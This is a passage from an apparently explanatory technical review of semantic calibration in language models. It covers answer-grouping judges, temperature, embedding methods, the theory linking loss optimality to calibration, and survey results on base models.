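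Merging answers with different meanings raises the confidence and can also raise the accuracy. Suppose the reference answer is Paris, and of ten sampled answers, four mean Rome, three mean Paris and the other three are all different. The model's top answer is Rome, which is wrong, with a confidence of 0.4. If the judge merges Rome with Paris, the confidence rises to 0.7, and the question counts as correct because the top class contains the reference answer. Merging is therefore the more dangerous mistake for a claim of good calibration.

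B can be any grouping rule, so a judge that consistently separates "Paris" from "Paris, on the Seine" is using a valid one. This becomes a problem when researchers present the result as calibration on meanings, or when they group answers by one rule and grade them by another.

Lamb and colleagues group answers with an entailment classifier but grade them by a different rule. They compare up to four answers from the top group with the reference and count the question as correct if any of them matches. This protects against odd phrasing, but it also gives credit to a group that contains one right answer among several wrong ones. An answer matches if it contains the exact reference, is a close fuzzy match for it, or shares enough words with it. If the reference were "King George V", the answer "King George VI" would pass because it contains the whole reference as a string.

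They also describe errors in the grouping itself. Entailment classifiers often fail to recognise "20" and "twenty" as the same answer, which splits a class. They can also treat nearby dates, such as 19 and 20 December 1988, as equivalent, which merges two classes. Lamb and colleagues convert numbers to digits and dates to a standard format before grouping. The instructions that Nakkiran and colleagues give their extraction model have much the same effect.

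In the hand checks described earlier, automatic grouping was wrong in roughly 5 to 20% of cases, which is enough to matter. Those checks covered other judges, so they give only a rough idea of how often the Qwen judge used by Nakkiran and colleagues is wrong.

Suppose that all 50 answers to a question mean Paris and the judge compares each with the first. If it wrongly rejects 5% of them, the recorded confidence is about 0.95 instead of 1, and if it rejects 15%, about 0.85. A model that is always right on such questions would then look underconfident by about 5 or 15 percentage points. Judge errors mostly lower the confidence when nearly all the answers agree, because few differing answers remain that could be wrongly merged. Wrong merges are more likely to raise it when the answers are scattered.

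Nakkiran and colleagues' mathematics results don't depend on a pairwise judge. They are a useful check because good calibration there can't come from a judge merging answers that differ in meaning.

### How precise an answer has to be

Even a perfect judge needs a rule for grouping answers that differ in precision. Suppose a model is asked for someone's birthplace ten times and answers "Seattle" four times, "Spokane" three times and "Washington State" three times. "Washington State" is compatible with either city, but the cities are not compatible with each other, so no grouping can put every compatible pair together and keep every incompatible pair apart. If the researcher groups by city, the top answer is Seattle with a confidence of 0.4, while grouping by state gives Washington State a confidence of 1.

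Both numbers can be calibrated, because one is the model's confidence in the city and the other is its confidence in the state. The model may be right about the city on 40% of such questions and right about the state on all of them. A person told only that the model is "100% confident" could easily apply that figure to the city.

Nakkiran and colleagues' rule keeps only the most precise part of a location. It leaves "Washington State" unchanged when that is the whole answer, so the judge still has to decide whether it agrees with "Seattle".

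The reference answer may also be more or less precise than the model's answers. Lamb and colleagues found that standard marking methods penalise a full date when the reference gives only a year, so they accept any date in the right year. This fixes the marking, but the confidence can be too low if the grouping still treats those dates as different answers. For example, if ten answers give five different dates in the correct year, two answers each, every answer counts as correct but the confidence is only 0.2.

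### Wrong reference answers and discarded replies

Some of the dataset's reference answers may be wrong. If 5% of references are wrong at random, and a model's answers almost never match a wrong reference, a calibrated model's measured accuracy falls by 5% of its value at every level of confidence, from 1 to 0.95 at a confidence of 1 and from 0.3 to 0.285 at a confidence of 0.3. The model then looks overconfident, mostly at high confidence. If the wrong references are common misconceptions, the model may repeat them and be marked correct.

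Incomplete references have a similar effect. If a question has two correct answers and the dataset lists only one, a model that prefers the other looks confidently wrong. Missed matches between answers tend to make a model look underconfident at high confidence, so the two errors can offset each other. A calibration curve that lies on the diagonal at high confidence might reflect accurate measurement or two errors of similar size. Telling these apart requires checking a sample of the groupings and references by hand.

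Discarding replies changes the distribution being tested. The filter that Nakkiran and colleagues apply in the concise mathematics runs removes any response with more than 15 characters before the first line break. The remaining replies estimate the model's confidence given that it answers briefly:

π′(k) = probability of a short reply in class k / probability of any short reply

Suppose 30 of 50 replies are short and 24 of those agree. The confidence computed from the short replies alone is 24/30, or 0.8. If all 20 long replies reached the same answer as the 24, the share over the full set would be 44/50, or 0.88. If none did, it would be 24/50, or 0.48. Dropping the long replies also leaves fewer samples, which increases the same-sample bias.

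The filter is useful because Nakkiran and colleagues want to compare immediate answers with reasoned ones, and mixing them would blur the comparison. But the result then applies only to a model's short replies, and the 15-character limit is a rough way to identify immediate answers. A correct answer such as 15√3/2 takes 20 characters in LaTeX, the notation used for mathematical formulas, so the filter could remove it even if the model did no reasoning.

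### Why temperature 1 is special

The pretraining loss is computed from the same probabilities that the model samples from at temperature 1. At any other temperature T, the sampler raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. If a model chooses between two one-token answers with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, a temperature of 0.5 squares both and rescales them to 0.84 and 0.16. Since its accuracy hasn't changed, a model that was calibrated at temperature 1 now looks overconfident by 14 percentage points.

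With longer answers, changing the temperature can change which answer is most likely. Suppose a model can say "Paris" in three ways that differ in their first token, each with a probability of 0.2, and "Rome" in only one way, with a probability of 0.4. At a temperature of 1, Paris is more likely, with a total probability of 0.6. At a temperature of 0.5, the total for Paris falls to about 0.43, and Rome becomes more likely, at 0.57. A low temperature favours answers with one dominant wording, regardless of whether they are true.

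Researchers have often sampled at temperatures below 1. Kuhn and colleagues used 0.5 in their work on semantic entropy, which aimed to rank answers by uncertainty. This is reasonable for ranking, but the resulting shares are weak evidence of whether the trained distribution is calibrated.

In *Semantic-Level Confidence Calibration of Language Models via Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) studied how temperature affects semantic calibration in pretrained and fine-tuned models, and found that a single well-chosen temperature for all tokens improves it. We would expect an improvement over temperature 0.5 if a model is calibrated at temperature 1, but an improvement over temperature 1 is possible only if the model wasn't perfectly calibrated there.

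Lamb and colleagues' 2026 paper makes both comparisons, for three instruct models with seven or eight billion parameters. It calls an instruct model at temperature 1 the "base model", so its finding that "base models" are often poorly calibrated isn't about models that have only been pretrained. The researchers compared temperatures of 0.5 and 1 with a temperature fitted to about 60,000 questions with reference answers. They sampled ten answers per question from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SQuAD, whose questions each come with a passage containing the answer.

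The fitted temperature generally gave the best combination of calibration and discrimination. At temperature 1, the models were poorly calibrated on TriviaQA and Natural Questions but well calibrated on SQuAD, where fitting the temperature mainly improved discrimination. For the Qwen model on TriviaQA, the AUROC of entropy computed from shares of samples was 0.77 at temperature 1, 0.83 at 0.5 and 0.85 at the fitted temperature.

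Lamb and colleagues also tried more flexible corrections, including one that sets a different temperature for each token, but the single temperature did better. Their explanation is that flexible methods reduce the loss partly by fitting common filler words, which have little to do with the answer, whereas a single temperature has to suit the whole response. *Semantic Calibration of LLMs Through the Lens of Temperature Scaling* (2025) also reports that a single temperature can improve semantic calibration when researchers fit it with a suitable loss.

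These results are useful to anyone who wants reliable confidence estimates from an instruct model. They don't show that calibration emerges from pretraining, because the temperature was fitted using thousands of questions with known answers. Testing for emergence requires leaving the temperature at 1.

### Replacing classes with embeddings

Another way to deal with the difficulties of grouping is to avoid classes altogether. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. Texts with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. *Eigenvalue Calibration for Semantic Embeddings of Large Language Models* (Gruber, Walha and colleagues, 2026) uses these arrows to measure how closely texts agree.

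They sample m answers to a question, turn each into an arrow e of length 1, and compute the matrix

D = (1/m) Σ e eᵀ

where e eᵀ is the table of products of every pair of numbers in e. The eigenvalues of D measure how much of the answers' total weight lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions, and they add up to 1. If all the arrows point the same way, the largest eigenvalue is 1. If all are perpendicular to one another, it is 1/m. The largest eigenvalue thus takes the place of the top answer's share. If every class had a single arrow, perpendicular to those of all other classes, the two would be equal.

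The embeddings of competing answers are seldom perpendicular. Gruber and colleagues give the example of a TriviaQA question about what Bollywood, Hollywood and Lollywood have in common. Of 20 answers from Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini, eight were correct (they are film industries) and 12 were wrong (they concern filmmaking in the Indian subcontinent). The most common answer has a share of 0.6, but the largest eigenvalue is 0.81 because the two answers are similar. Counting similar answers as partial agreement is a weakness if the goal is to know whether an answer is correct. "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D" name different drug targets, but an embedding model might give them nearly identical embeddings, and they would then count as agreement.

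Gruber and colleagues also define calibration differently. They group questions with similar matrices D, compute the same kind of matrix from the arrows of the reference answers, and compare the largest eigenvalues, rather than primarily measuring how often the top answer is right. They prove that grouping questions by largest eigenvalue alone isn't enough. The reference answers to unrelated questions point in many directions, which lowers the largest eigenvalue of their combined matrix and can make even a calibrated model look overconfident. They therefore sort the questions into eight bins by largest eigenvalue and divide each bin into five clusters of questions with similar matrices.

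These clusters are approximate, so some of that false overconfidence may remain. For Phi-4 Mini on Natural Questions, using eight bins, the calibration error was 0.28 with three clusters per bin, 0.19 with five and 0.22 with seven.

Gruber and colleagues found overconfidence in all three models they tested (Phi-4, Phi-4 Mini and Llama 4 Maverick), on both TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They also found it in every case when they used a second embedding model. To correct this, they raised every eigenvalue to the power 1/T and rescaled the results, with T fitted on 300 questions. For Phi-4 Mini on TriviaQA, this reduced the eigenvalue calibration error from 0.36 to 0.21. Adjusting the sampling temperature, as Lamb and colleagues proposed in 2025, reduced it only to 0.30, though that method aims at a different kind of calibration.

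The overconfidence is weak evidence against emergent calibration, since Gruber and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which alone would make a calibrated model overconfident. In small samples, the largest eigenvalue in their method also comes out too high, as the top answer's share does, although they found that this bias was small from about 20 answers onward. Embeddings avoid a yes-or-no decision about each pair of answers, but the embedding model still determines how similar two answers are, and its mistakes are harder to spot than a wrong "yes" from a judge.

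## The theory of why predicting tokens could calibrate meanings

A base model is overconfident if, on questions where its semantic confidence is 70%, its top answer is right only 60% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that such a model could lower its loss by giving its top answer slightly less probability on all such questions. If pretraining rarely misses improvements that simple, pretrained models should rarely be overconfident in this way. Turning this idea into an explanation takes three steps, and Nakkiran and colleagues fully prove only one.

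### What overconfidence costs

To be calibrated, the model has to lower its confidence from 0.7 to 0.6. This lowers the log-odds, ln(c / (1 − c)) for a confidence c, from 0.85 to 0.41, a change of −0.44. The model can make this change by multiplying the probability of every string in its top class by e^−0.44, or about 0.64, and then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1. Each string in the top class then has 6/7 of its old probability, and every other string has 4/3 of its old probability.

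The loss on a question is −log of the probability the model gave to the reference text. The loss rises by ln(7/6), or 0.154, on the 60% of questions where that text belongs to the top class, and falls by ln(4/3), or 0.288, on the other 40%. On average, the loss falls by 0.4 × 0.288 − 0.6 × 0.154, or about 0.023 nats per question.

This partly explains how a loss defined without reference to meaning could produce calibration on meanings. The adjustment multiplies the probability of every wording of an answer by the same factor, so its effect on the loss depends only on whether the reference text belongs to the top class.

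The model also doesn't need to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Lowering its confidence on all of these questions, including the 60% it gets right, reduces its average loss. But it does need some estimate of its own confidence. An image classifier outputs its confidence directly, while a language model outputs only next-token probabilities, and much of the theory concerns this difference.

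The gain shrinks quickly as the gap between confidence and accuracy narrows. If the top answer were right 69% of the time instead of 60%, correcting the confidence would gain only 0.00024 nats, about a hundredth as much.

### Tilting a model's answers

The adjustment in the example is a case of exponential tilting. In general, tilting assigns a number w(z) to every string z and changes the model's probabilities to

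p̃(z | x) = p(z | x) e^w(z) / Σ p(z′ | x) e^w(z′)

where the sum is over all strings z′. Strings with a positive w gain probability relative to the rest, and strings with a negative w lose it.

Semantic calibration involves a particular family of tilts, which Nakkiran and colleagues call W_B. Each member of the family has a function τ that takes a confidence and returns a number between −1 and 1. For a question with confidence c,

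w(z) = τ(c) if B puts z in the top class, and 0 otherwise

Such a tilt changes the log-odds of the top class by exactly τ(c). A single τ can lower confidences near 0.7, raise those near 0.4 and leave those near 0.9 unchanged. It must adjust any two questions with the same confidence by the same amount, and it doesn't change the relative probabilities of different wordings of the same answer.

A model is locally loss-optimal for W_B if no tilt in the family would lower its average loss. This differs from the usual local minimum, where no small change to a network's parameters would lower the loss, because a tilt changes the model's output. The requirement is modest enough that the forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning meets the equivalent condition for weather, since changing "30%" to any other figure would raise her loss. She could do much better by looking at the sky, but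 the condition covers only relabelling her forecasts.

### Calibration and local loss optimality are equivalent

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, for any collapsing function B and any distribution of questions, a model is perfectly B-confidence-calibrated if and only if it is locally loss-optimal for W_B.

The proof considers what happens as the strength of a tilt increases from zero. Let ε be the strength, so that the tilt changes the log-odds of the top class by ετ(c), and let a be 1 if the reference answer is in the top class and 0 if it isn't. The loss on one question then changes by

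−ετ(c)a + ln(1 − c + c e^(ετ(c)))

The first term comes from multiplying the probability of the top class, and the second from rescaling. At ε = 0, the slope of this expression is τ(c)(c − a). Averaged over all questions, the slope is

E[τ(c)(c − a)]

If no tilt lowers the loss, the average slope can't be negative for any function τ. It can't be positive either, because −τ is also in the family and would have a negative slope. The average is therefore zero for every τ, including one that is nonzero only around a confidence of 0.7. That is possible only if average accuracy equals confidence at every level, which is the definition of calibration.

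For the other direction, suppose the model is calibrated, so that the slope at ε = 0 is zero for every τ. The loss is convex in ε, meaning that its slope never decreases as ε grows. The loss therefore has its minimum at ε = 0, and no tilt of any strength can lower it.

In the opening example, with τ = −1 at a confidence of 0.7, the slope is −0.1, the gap between accuracy and confidence. The loss initially falls at 0.1 nats per unit of tilt and reaches its minimum at a tilt of 0.44.

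The equivalence builds on earlier work by Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) studied predictors of yes-or-no outcomes. A loss is proper if reporting the true probability gives the lowest average loss. Cross-entropy and squared error are proper. Nakkiran and colleagues extended the argument to language models by tilting the probabilities of whole classes of strings, and their general theorem covers many other kinds of calibration.

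The theorem holds for any B, so meaning has no special role in it. If models are calibrated on meanings but not on some other grouping, the reason must lie in the later steps of the argument.

### How much loss for how much error

No real model is perfectly calibrated, so the theory also needs a version for models that are only nearly optimal. Let CE be the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, measured separately at every exact confidence. Let Gap be the largest reduction in average loss that any tilt of the top class could achieve, now allowing changes in log-odds of up to 4. For cross-entropy, Nakkiran and colleagues' quantitative theorem becomes

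2 CE² ≤ Gap ≤ 4 CE

If all of a model's questions are like the opening example, its CE is 0.1, so the possible reduction must be between 0.02 and 0.4 nats. The actual reduction is 0.023 nats, close to the lower limit.

The left-hand inequality is the one that helps explain calibration, because it implies that CE is at most √(Gap/2). If training leaves at most 0.005 nats per question to gain, CE is at most 0.05. Guaranteeing a CE of at most 0.02 requires a Gap of no more than 0.0008 nats, a thousandth of the entropy of the ten answers about France. The "easy win" in Nakkiran and colleagues' argument is therefore simple, but it can be very small. Whether pretraining makes improvements that small depends on the training process, which this theorem doesn't cover.

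The theorem also allows tilts that no network is likely to learn. The model described earlier, which is always wrong at a confidence of 0.49 and always right at 0.51, has a CE of 0.49. Correcting it would take a τ that is strongly negative at 0.49 and strongly positive at 0.51. Błasiok and colleagues, in their work on proper losses, allow only corrections that vary gradually with the model's prediction. They obtain bounds with the same constants, 2 and 4, for a smoothed calibration error in which errors at neighbouring confidences can cancel. This fits the use of SmoothECE to test the theory, because if training removes only gradual miscalibration, researchers should use a measure that mostly ignores abrupt miscalibration.

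### Making the change one token at a time

A tilt applies to whole answers, but a language model generates one token at a time. To lower the probability of answers that mean Paris, it has to adjust the probabilities of the first token before any of the answer exists, then those of the second token, and so on.

Nakkiran and colleagues show that the necessary adjustment has a simple form. The tilted model multiplies the original probability of each possible next token by

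1 + (e^τ(c) − 1) g

and rescales the results to sum to 1. Here g is the probability that the original model's answer will end up in the top class if it continues with that token. The formula works because the tilt multiplies the probability of a completed answer by e^τ(c) if it falls in the top class and by 1 if it doesn't. Among all the answers that begin with a given token, a fraction g get the first factor and a fraction 1 − g the second, which averages out to the expression above.

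Suppose a model answers the question about France with one of three first tokens. "Paris" has a probability of 0.4 and always leads to an answer meaning Paris. "It's" also has a probability of 0.4, and continues with "Paris" three times out of four and with "Rome" otherwise. "Rome" has a probability of 0.2. The model's confidence in Paris is 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.75, or 0.7. The table shows how the tilt that lowers that confidence to 0.6 changes the first-token probabilities.

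| First token | Old probability | g | Factor | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.40 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| It's | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| Rome | 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |

Changing only the first token's probabilities lowers the confidence just to 0.64, because an answer that starts with "It's" still has a 75% chance of meaning Paris. Applying the same formula to the second token lowers the probability of "Paris" after "It's" from 0.75 to 0.66, and the total becomes 0.34 + 0.39 × 0.66, or 0.60.

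If the answer has already begun with "Paris", every continuation has g = 1, so all the factors are equal and the rescaling cancels them. The tilt therefore changes the probabilities only of tokens that affect which answer the model gives.

To apply the formula, the model needs its original token probabilities, its confidence c at the start, and g for each possible next token. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can compute the tilted probabilities from these quantities. The quantities c and g are harder to obtain because both are predictions about text the model hasn't written yet. They are probably easy to estimate when the question is what the capital of France is, but for a word problem that takes ten lines of working, estimating them may be as hard as solving the problem.

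### Which steps have a proof

The full argument runs from a model's ability to foresee its own answers to its calibration.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| A model that can easily predict its own answer distribution can easily learn the tilts in W_B | Conjecture; Nakkiran and colleagues prove that such a model could compute the tilts, but not that training would find them |
| Pretraining leaves almost nothing to gain from tilts that are easy to learn | Assumption; Błasiok and colleagues prove a weaker result about simpler networks |
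| A model with nothing to gain from the tilts is semantically calibrated | Proved, in both directions |

The middle step carries most of the weight. Without it, the theorem only restates calibration in terms of loss.

Minimizing a proper loss doesn't guarantee calibration, as Błasiok and colleagues show with logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Half the cases in their example are negative, spread evenly over values of x from −3 to 1, and half are positive, spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true probability of a positive case is 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression has to fit a smooth S-shaped curve, and the curve with the lowest loss passes through about 0.81 at x = 1, where the true probability changes from 0.5 to 1. A constant prediction of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated but would have a higher loss.

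Logistic regression can't represent a corrected version of its own curve, but a neural network usually can with a few more layers. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that if adding layers would noticeably improve a leading model, its developers would already have done so. They also conjecture that the usual training algorithm finds such simple corrections by itself, though they call this conjecture informal and speculative. They prove that calibration follows if training minimizes loss plus a penalty for complexity, provided that a correction adds little complexity. It is not known whether neural network training resembles this procedure.

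*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) came closer to the missing step. Multicalibration requires a predictor to be calibrated within many subgroups as well as overall. In the theorem, the subgroups are those that a network with k nodes can pick out, and the predictor is a larger network with n nodes. If the larger network's squared error is within ε of the lowest possible for its size, its calibration error on these subgroups is at most √(α + ε). For any α, this bound holds for all but at most (k + 2)/α values of n.

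The proof starts with a network that is miscalibrated by more than that on some subgroup. Adding k + 2 nodes can correct the fault and lower the squared error by more than α + ε. Since the network was within ε of the best for its size, the best possible error must fall by more than α between size n and size n + k + 2. The squared error lies between 0 and 1, so it can fall that much at only a limited number of sizes. With k = 1,000 and α = 0.0001, which corresponds to a calibration error of 0.01 if ε is negligible, the guarantee can fail at no more than about ten million sizes, a small share if n could be anywhere in the billions.

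The theorem still falls well short of what the theory of semantic calibration needs. It covers only predictors of a single yes-or-no outcome, and it assumes a network with nearly the lowest possible loss without explaining how to find one. Błasiok and colleagues call this setting, with its unlimited data and computing power, highly unrealistic. Nakkiran and colleagues require much less than a global optimum, only that no simple tilt would lower a base model's loss further, but they have no proof that real training achieves even that.

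The history of image classifiers gives the assumption some indirect support. Some well-known classifiers were badly overconfident despite being trained with cross-entropy. Błasiok and colleagues attribute this to repeated training on small datasets until the networks fitted them almost perfectly, which lowers the loss on the training images but not necessarily on new ones. Calibration on new images requires local optimality on those images. Large language models typically see most of their training text only once, so lowering the training loss is nearly the same as lowering the loss on new text. Nakkiran and colleagues add that developers of language models monitor the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, whereas developers of classifiers often monitor only the number of errors. This explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the difference had been observed.

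### What "easy to learn" means

The theory needs a way to tell which tilts are easy to learn. Without one, it could fit any result, because we could say the tilts were easy if a model turned out to be calibrated and hard if it didn't.

Nakkiran and colleagues use LoRA, a method that adapts a model by training a small number of added parameters while the original ones stay fixed. They predict that a base model will be semantically calibrated if a LoRA adapter can easily learn to output the model's own answer distribution directly from the question. When the model reasons before answering, the adapter would have to predict how often the model would reach each answer without generating the reasoning.

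The adapter learns from the model's own answers, right or wrong, so this test needs no answer key. Researchers can predict from the questions alone whether the model will be calibrated, and only then check its accuracy, which could show that the theory's prediction was wrong.

The test simplifies the theory in two ways. The token formula uses estimates at every point in the answer, while the adapter predicts only before the first token. Nakkiran and colleagues consider this the hardest point to predict from. The adapter also has to learn the whole answer distribution, although the tilts use only the probability of the top class. Both simplifications seem to make the test stricter than necessary, so a model could fail it and still be calibrated.

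The test measures a task that should be related to the one in the assumption about pretraining, but isn't the same. The assumption concerns how easily a model could learn to be a tilted version of itself, while the test measures how easily it learns to predict its own answers. Nakkiran and colleagues also set no threshold for how well an adapter must do before the task counts as easy, so the theory can predict that models with better adapters will tend to be better calibrated, but not how large the calibration error will be.

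### Training text and test questions

The equivalence theorem shows that a model that is locally loss-optimal on one distribution of text is calibrated on that same distribution. It doesn't strictly apply to the experiments, because they test models on TriviaQA questions preceded by five solved examples, and developers don't pretrain models on that distribution.

Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining text is so large and varied that a model behaves as if it had trained on each test set. They also sketch a more careful version, based on multicalibration. In the earlier example, a model with 70% confidence was right 90% of the time in geography and 50% of the time in history. No tilt in W_B would help it on an equal mixture of the two. If it can tell the subjects apart, however, it can tilt upward in geography and downward in history, which would gain about 0.10 nats per question.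 Once no subject-specific tilt would lower its loss, the model is calibrated on each subject separately. By the same reasoning, a base model should be calibrated on several test sets at once if it can recognise which kind of question it has been given, which is a mild condition for datasets as different as trivia and algebra.

A low overall loss guarantees less about calibration on kinds of questions that are rarer in the pretraining text, though. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that each test set resembles a "reasonably-sized" part of that text. Suppose that training leaves only a millionth of a nat to gain per passage, averaged over all text. If one passage in ten thousand resembles a trivia question, and all the remaining gain is in those passages, it averages 0.01 nats for each of them. Under the quantitative bound, the calibration error on those passages could then be as high as 0.07.

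Another difficulty is that the loss rewards a model for predicting text even when the text is false. If most pages that discuss some belief repeat a misconception, a locally loss-optimal model will be calibrated to what the pages contain. Nakkiran and colleagues say that TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, fails their requirement, and they would not count miscalibration there against the theory. But models aren't always miscalibrated on TruthfulQA. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration when their largest models chose among listed options. The exemption is reasonable, but the theory would be very hard to refute if researchers could declare a dataset out of distribution after seeing a bad result.

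### Why the argument stops at the top answer

The theory might seem to prove too much. Full calibration, which concerns the probabilities of all the answers together, has its own family of tilts. Each tilt in it can look at the model's whole answer distribution and adjust every class by a different amount. The equivalence theorem holds for this larger family, and so does a version of the token formula, in which the factor is a sum over classes:

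Σ e^τ(k) g(k), over all classes k

Here g(k) is the probability that the answer will end up in class k if it continues with the token in question, and τ(k) is the adjustment for that class.

The argument fails for full calibration because its assumption about training doesn't hold. A tilt in W_B depends only on the model's confidence, and many questions produce similar confidences. But a tilt for full calibration can depend on the entire answer distribution, which almost never repeats. There are far too many such tilts to learn from any realistic amount of text, just as there are too many possible predictions to test full calibration. So the theory gives no reason to expect the probabilities of a model's second and third most likely answers to be accurate as well.

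Language models may achieve some intermediate kinds of calibration. One kind requires that if we collect a model's most likely answers until their probabilities add up to at least 90%, the correct answer is among them at least 90% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues show that this would follow from local loss optimality for another family of tilts, which raise or lower the probabilities of all the answers in such a set together. They don't establish that this family is easy to learn.

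### A related argument about hallucination

The argument by Kalai and colleagues that a calibrated base model must make some mistakes relies on much the same mathematics. They start from a set E of |E| plausible false statements and consider the strings to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. Their measure of miscalibration, δ, is the difference between how often the model's output falls among those strings and how often real text does. An auditor could estimate δ by comparing samples of training text and generated text, without judging whether any of it is true.

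Kalai and colleagues then multiply the probabilities of all strings above the threshold by a factor s and rescale the whole distribution to sum to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the loss has magnitude δ, so if δ isn't zero, some other value of s would lower the loss. This is exponential tilting again, with s in place of e^τ and the strings above the threshold in place of the top class. If 70% of a model's output but only 60% of real text were above the threshold, the best s would lower the loss by 0.023 nats, as in the opening example. The argument also works for answers to prompts, with a single s for all prompts.

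A small δ is a much weaker property than semantic calibration. A model that gave every possible string the same probability would have a δ of zero. Or suppose a question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers, which puts the threshold at 1/364. If a model gives one date a probability of 70% and another 30%, both are far above the threshold. Changing the split to 60–40 wouldn't change δ, however much it improved the model's calibration. Kalai and colleagues' argument therefore doesn't establish semantic calibration, although it and the argument for semantic calibration both depend on the assumption that pretraining finds simple ways to lower the loss.

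What δ does provide is a lower limit on errors. Give a model's probabilities the task of separating true statements from false ones in an evenly mixed set, using the threshold. The model's own rate of false statements is then at least

2 × (share misclassified) − (valid answers / false answers) − δ

At least 38% of the model's answers about birthdays will be wrong if its probabilities misclassify 20% of birthday statements, δ is 0.01, and both the right date and "I don't know" count as valid answers. A model could avoid this only with a large δ, which cross-entropy training discourages. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had reached a similar conclusion in a simpler setting without prompts. The result is compatible with semantic calibration, since a semantically calibrated model is wrong on 40% of the questions where its confidence is 60%. Sampling such a model's answers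 repeatedly would give some warning of these errors.

### Three predictions

Nakkiran and colleagues draw three predictions from the theory. The first is that base models will be semantically calibrated when they answer directly, because they can usually predict what kind of answer they will give. It shouldn't matter whether the answer is one word or a full sentence, since the wording doesn't change which class it belongs to. It also shouldn't matter much whether the model is good at the task. A small model that usually gets arithmetic wrong can still be calibrated if its answers are scattered enough to match its low accuracy. Model size has no explicit role in the theory, though it may affect how well a model can predict its own answers.

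The second prediction is that training with other objectives can break calibration. Suppose a model has two candidate answers to a question, and on questions of this kind the first is right 60% of the time and the second 40%. Under cross-entropy, the model minimizes its expected loss by giving them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If training instead rewards the model with one point for each correct answer, sampling answers with those probabilities scores 0.52 points on average, while always giving the first answer scores 0.6. The reward therefore pushes the model's confidence toward 100% while its accuracy stays at 60%. The theory doesn't rule out calibration after such training, but it no longer gives a reason to expect calibration.

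Developers usually use cross-entropy loss to train models to imitate example answers, so the theory also covers instruct models that have had only this kind of further training. In the abstract of their conference version, Nakkiran and colleagues less precisely attribute the loss of calibration to "instruction-tuning procedures" in general.

The third prediction is that chain-of-thought reasoning can break calibration even in a base model. When a model works through a hard problem in writing, it generally can't predict its final answer before it starts, so it has no confidence estimate to guide the first token. The tilts in W_B are then no longer easy to learn. The same model might be calibrated when it has to answer immediately, though it would be right less often.

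Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had already made versions of these predictions. The theory adds a common explanation for them. The first prediction is the easiest to refute, since it should hold for base models of any family and for many kinds of question. For the second and third, the theory doesn't determine whether a miscalibrated model will be overconfident or underconfident.

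## Surveys of pretrained models across question types

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the prediction that base models are semantically calibrated, using 28 base models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They ran over 650 evaluations, including some on instruct models, each testing one model on one dataset in one answer style. The prediction covers base models that answer without reasoning first, which account for at most 224 of the evaluations (28 models × four datasets × two styles).

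Of the 28 base models, 15 are from Alibaba's Qwen family, seven are Google's Gemma models, four are from Mistral and two are Meta's Llama models. The paper's text calls the Google family "Gemini", but its table lists only Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. Models from the same developer probably share much of their training text, so the survey amounts to fewer than 28 independent tests.

Developers rarely publish the contents of their pretraining text, which may include many questions with answers. If it does, a base model has still been trained only to predict tokens, but some of those tokens were answers to quiz questions.

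### Four sets of questions

GSM8K problems take a few steps of arithmetic. In one solved example in the prompt, Weng earns $12 an hour for babysitting and works for 50 minutes, so she earns $10. OpenMathInstruct-2 problems are mostly harder. A competition-style problem in that dataset might ask how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5 (the answer is 40). About 16% of the problems in OpenMathInstruct-2 derive from GSM8K, so the two datasets overlap somewhat.

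The earlier question about Bollywood, Hollywood and Lollywood is from TriviaQA. SimpleQA also consists of factual questions, but its creators selected ones that were hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. An example might be who won a minor scientific prize in a particular year. To be calibrated on both datasets, a model must have high confidence on many TriviaQA questions and low confidence on most SimpleQA questions.

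### Errors of a few hundredths

On all four datasets, the reliability curves of nearly all the base models stayed close to the diagonal when the models answered directly. Of the six combinations of model type and answer style in the survey, only base models giving short answers and base models giving full sentences were reliably well calibrated. The table gives the SmoothECE of five base models on OpenMathInstruct-2.

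| Base model | Short answer | Full sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.017 | 0.031 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.030 | 0.024 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.026 | 0.037 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.019 | 0.043 |

These scores are not far above the lowest the method can be expected to give. Even a perfectly calibrated model would score about 0.007 on 10,000 questions if its confidences were spread evenly from 0 to 1, because the share of correct answers in any sample varies by chance. Using the same 50 samples to choose the top answer and measure its share would add a little more. The models can therefore have only a small amount of the broad overconfidence or underconfidence that SmoothECE can detect.

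In at least one exception, the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had a high calibration error on GSM8K when it answered in full sentences. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore slightly overstate their results when they write that all the base models they tested were well calibrated without chain-of-thought. The exception doesn't count against their theory, though, because an adapter trained on this model also had trouble predicting the model's own answers.

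### One word or a full sentence

If the survey had used only short answers, its results might have added only a little to what researchers already knew from multiple-choice tests. When a model answers "10" or "Paris", most of the probability of that meaning belongs to a single string of one or two tokens, so calibrated token probabilities would nearly guarantee calibrated answer probabilities.

Full sentences break this connection. The solved examples include "Weng earned only $10 yesterday" and "Natalia sold 72 clips in April and May combined", and a model that imitates them can express the same number in many ways. Each string has a low probability, and the model often generates several words before the number. Small errors in the token probabilities could easily add up to a large error in the probability of the answer.

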